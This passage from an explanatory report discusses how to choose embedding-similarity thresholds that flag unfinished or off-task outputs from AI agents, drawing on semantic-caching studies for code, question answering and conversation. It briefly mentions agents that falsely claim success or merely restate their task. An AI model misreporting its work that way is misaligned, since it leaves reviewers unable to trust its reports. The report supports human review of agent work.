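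This keeps the share of shuffled pairs that pass at 5%, but the miss rate and false alarm rate can still change because the encoders may rank real outputs differently. In the cache, the hit rate after matching rose from 57% to 76% on chatbot prompts and fell from 60% to 55% on Quora questions.

Matching also preserves any fault in the original threshold. Kulkarni and colleagues used an LLM to judge reused answers at the 0.55 threshold, and it rated only 2.1% to 3.9% of the sampled matches on those two datasets good enough to reuse. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge was a small Llama model that saw only the queries, and no person checked its verdicts. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend choosing the final threshold on separate examples labelled by people.

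### When no threshold helps

A threshold is useful only if unacceptable outputs tend to score lower than acceptable ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are unfinished, and finished and unfinished outputs have the same distribution of scores. A threshold that flags 30% of one group also flags 30% of the other, so it flags 60 unfinished outputs and 240 finished ones. Only 20% of the flags are right, which is the rate expected from flagging outputs at random. Moving the threshold changes the number of flags but not that percentage, and Youden's J is 0 at every threshold.

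If unfinished outputs score higher than finished ones, as restatements of the task may, flagging low scores does worse than flagging outputs at random. An upper limit could catch near-copies of the task, but it can't tell true claims of success from false ones.

Kulkarni and colleagues found a similar problem in the chatbot prompts. The judge accepted only 8.9% of even the closest tenth of matches, because many prompts shared a long template and differed only in the text inserted into it. A higher threshold would have kept mostly these pairs. On MOSS, a dataset of instructions, the judge by contrast accepted 74.5% of the closest tenth and 2.4% of the furthest, so a higher threshold would have helped a lot. If an agent's tasks all begin with the same page of standing instructions, removing that page before embedding the task will probably help more than adjusting the threshold.

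### Evidence for different types of task

There is little direct evidence on how to set thresholds by task type. None of the caching studies measures cosine similarity between tasks and agents' outputs separately for code, question answering and open writing, and most of their advice concerns queries.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, recommend a threshold of 0.90 for code queries and 0.75 for conversation. They say that code queries have similar embeddings because they share a limited vocabulary, so a request to sort a list in ascending order may match one for descending order. They report that 15% of matches between code queries are false at a threshold of 0.80 and 3% at 0.90, but describe no experiment behind these figures. Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models*,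 also argue for higher thresholds for code because small details of a request can change what the program must do, but they don't measure the effect either.

*Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026) describes a system that reuses stored code only when similarity is 0.995 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.995, the system gives the stored code to the model as a guide. It computes similarity as a weighted match of features such as the operation and the database tables, so these thresholds don't apply to cosine similarity.

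Code may need a lower threshold when an agent's output is compared with its task description, because a working program may share few words with the request that produced it. A threshold of 0.90 would probably flag most good code changes. A higher threshold may suit comparisons between two requests for code, which can look alike even when they need different programs.

A short factual answer such as "Highway 60" may score low against a long question even when it is what the user wanted. Operators could set a separate threshold for very short answers or embed each answer with a little context. In open writing, a good story may never use the words of its prompt. Closely related texts in the study by Macocco and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.50, so a threshold of 0.50 would have flagged many of them.

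Conversations also require a choice of which messages to embed. One baseline cache in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) embeds the most recent messages together as one text. According to Xin and Abouelseoud, that study found that embedding distance separated acceptable from unacceptable reuse of cached responses with an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.74, while a model trained on judges' verdicts reached 0.75 to 0.89. An agent in a long conversation may likewise need a short, current statement of its task for the comparison, because the first message may no longer describe what the user wants.

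If a group has too few labelled outputs, an operator can start from its shuffled baseline and adjust the threshold as reviews come in. Iyengar and colleagues propose something similar for caches, raising the threshold when users reject too many reused answers. Reviewers of an agent's work should also see some outputs that passed, because if they review only the flagged ones, they can find false alarms but not outputs that should have been flagged.
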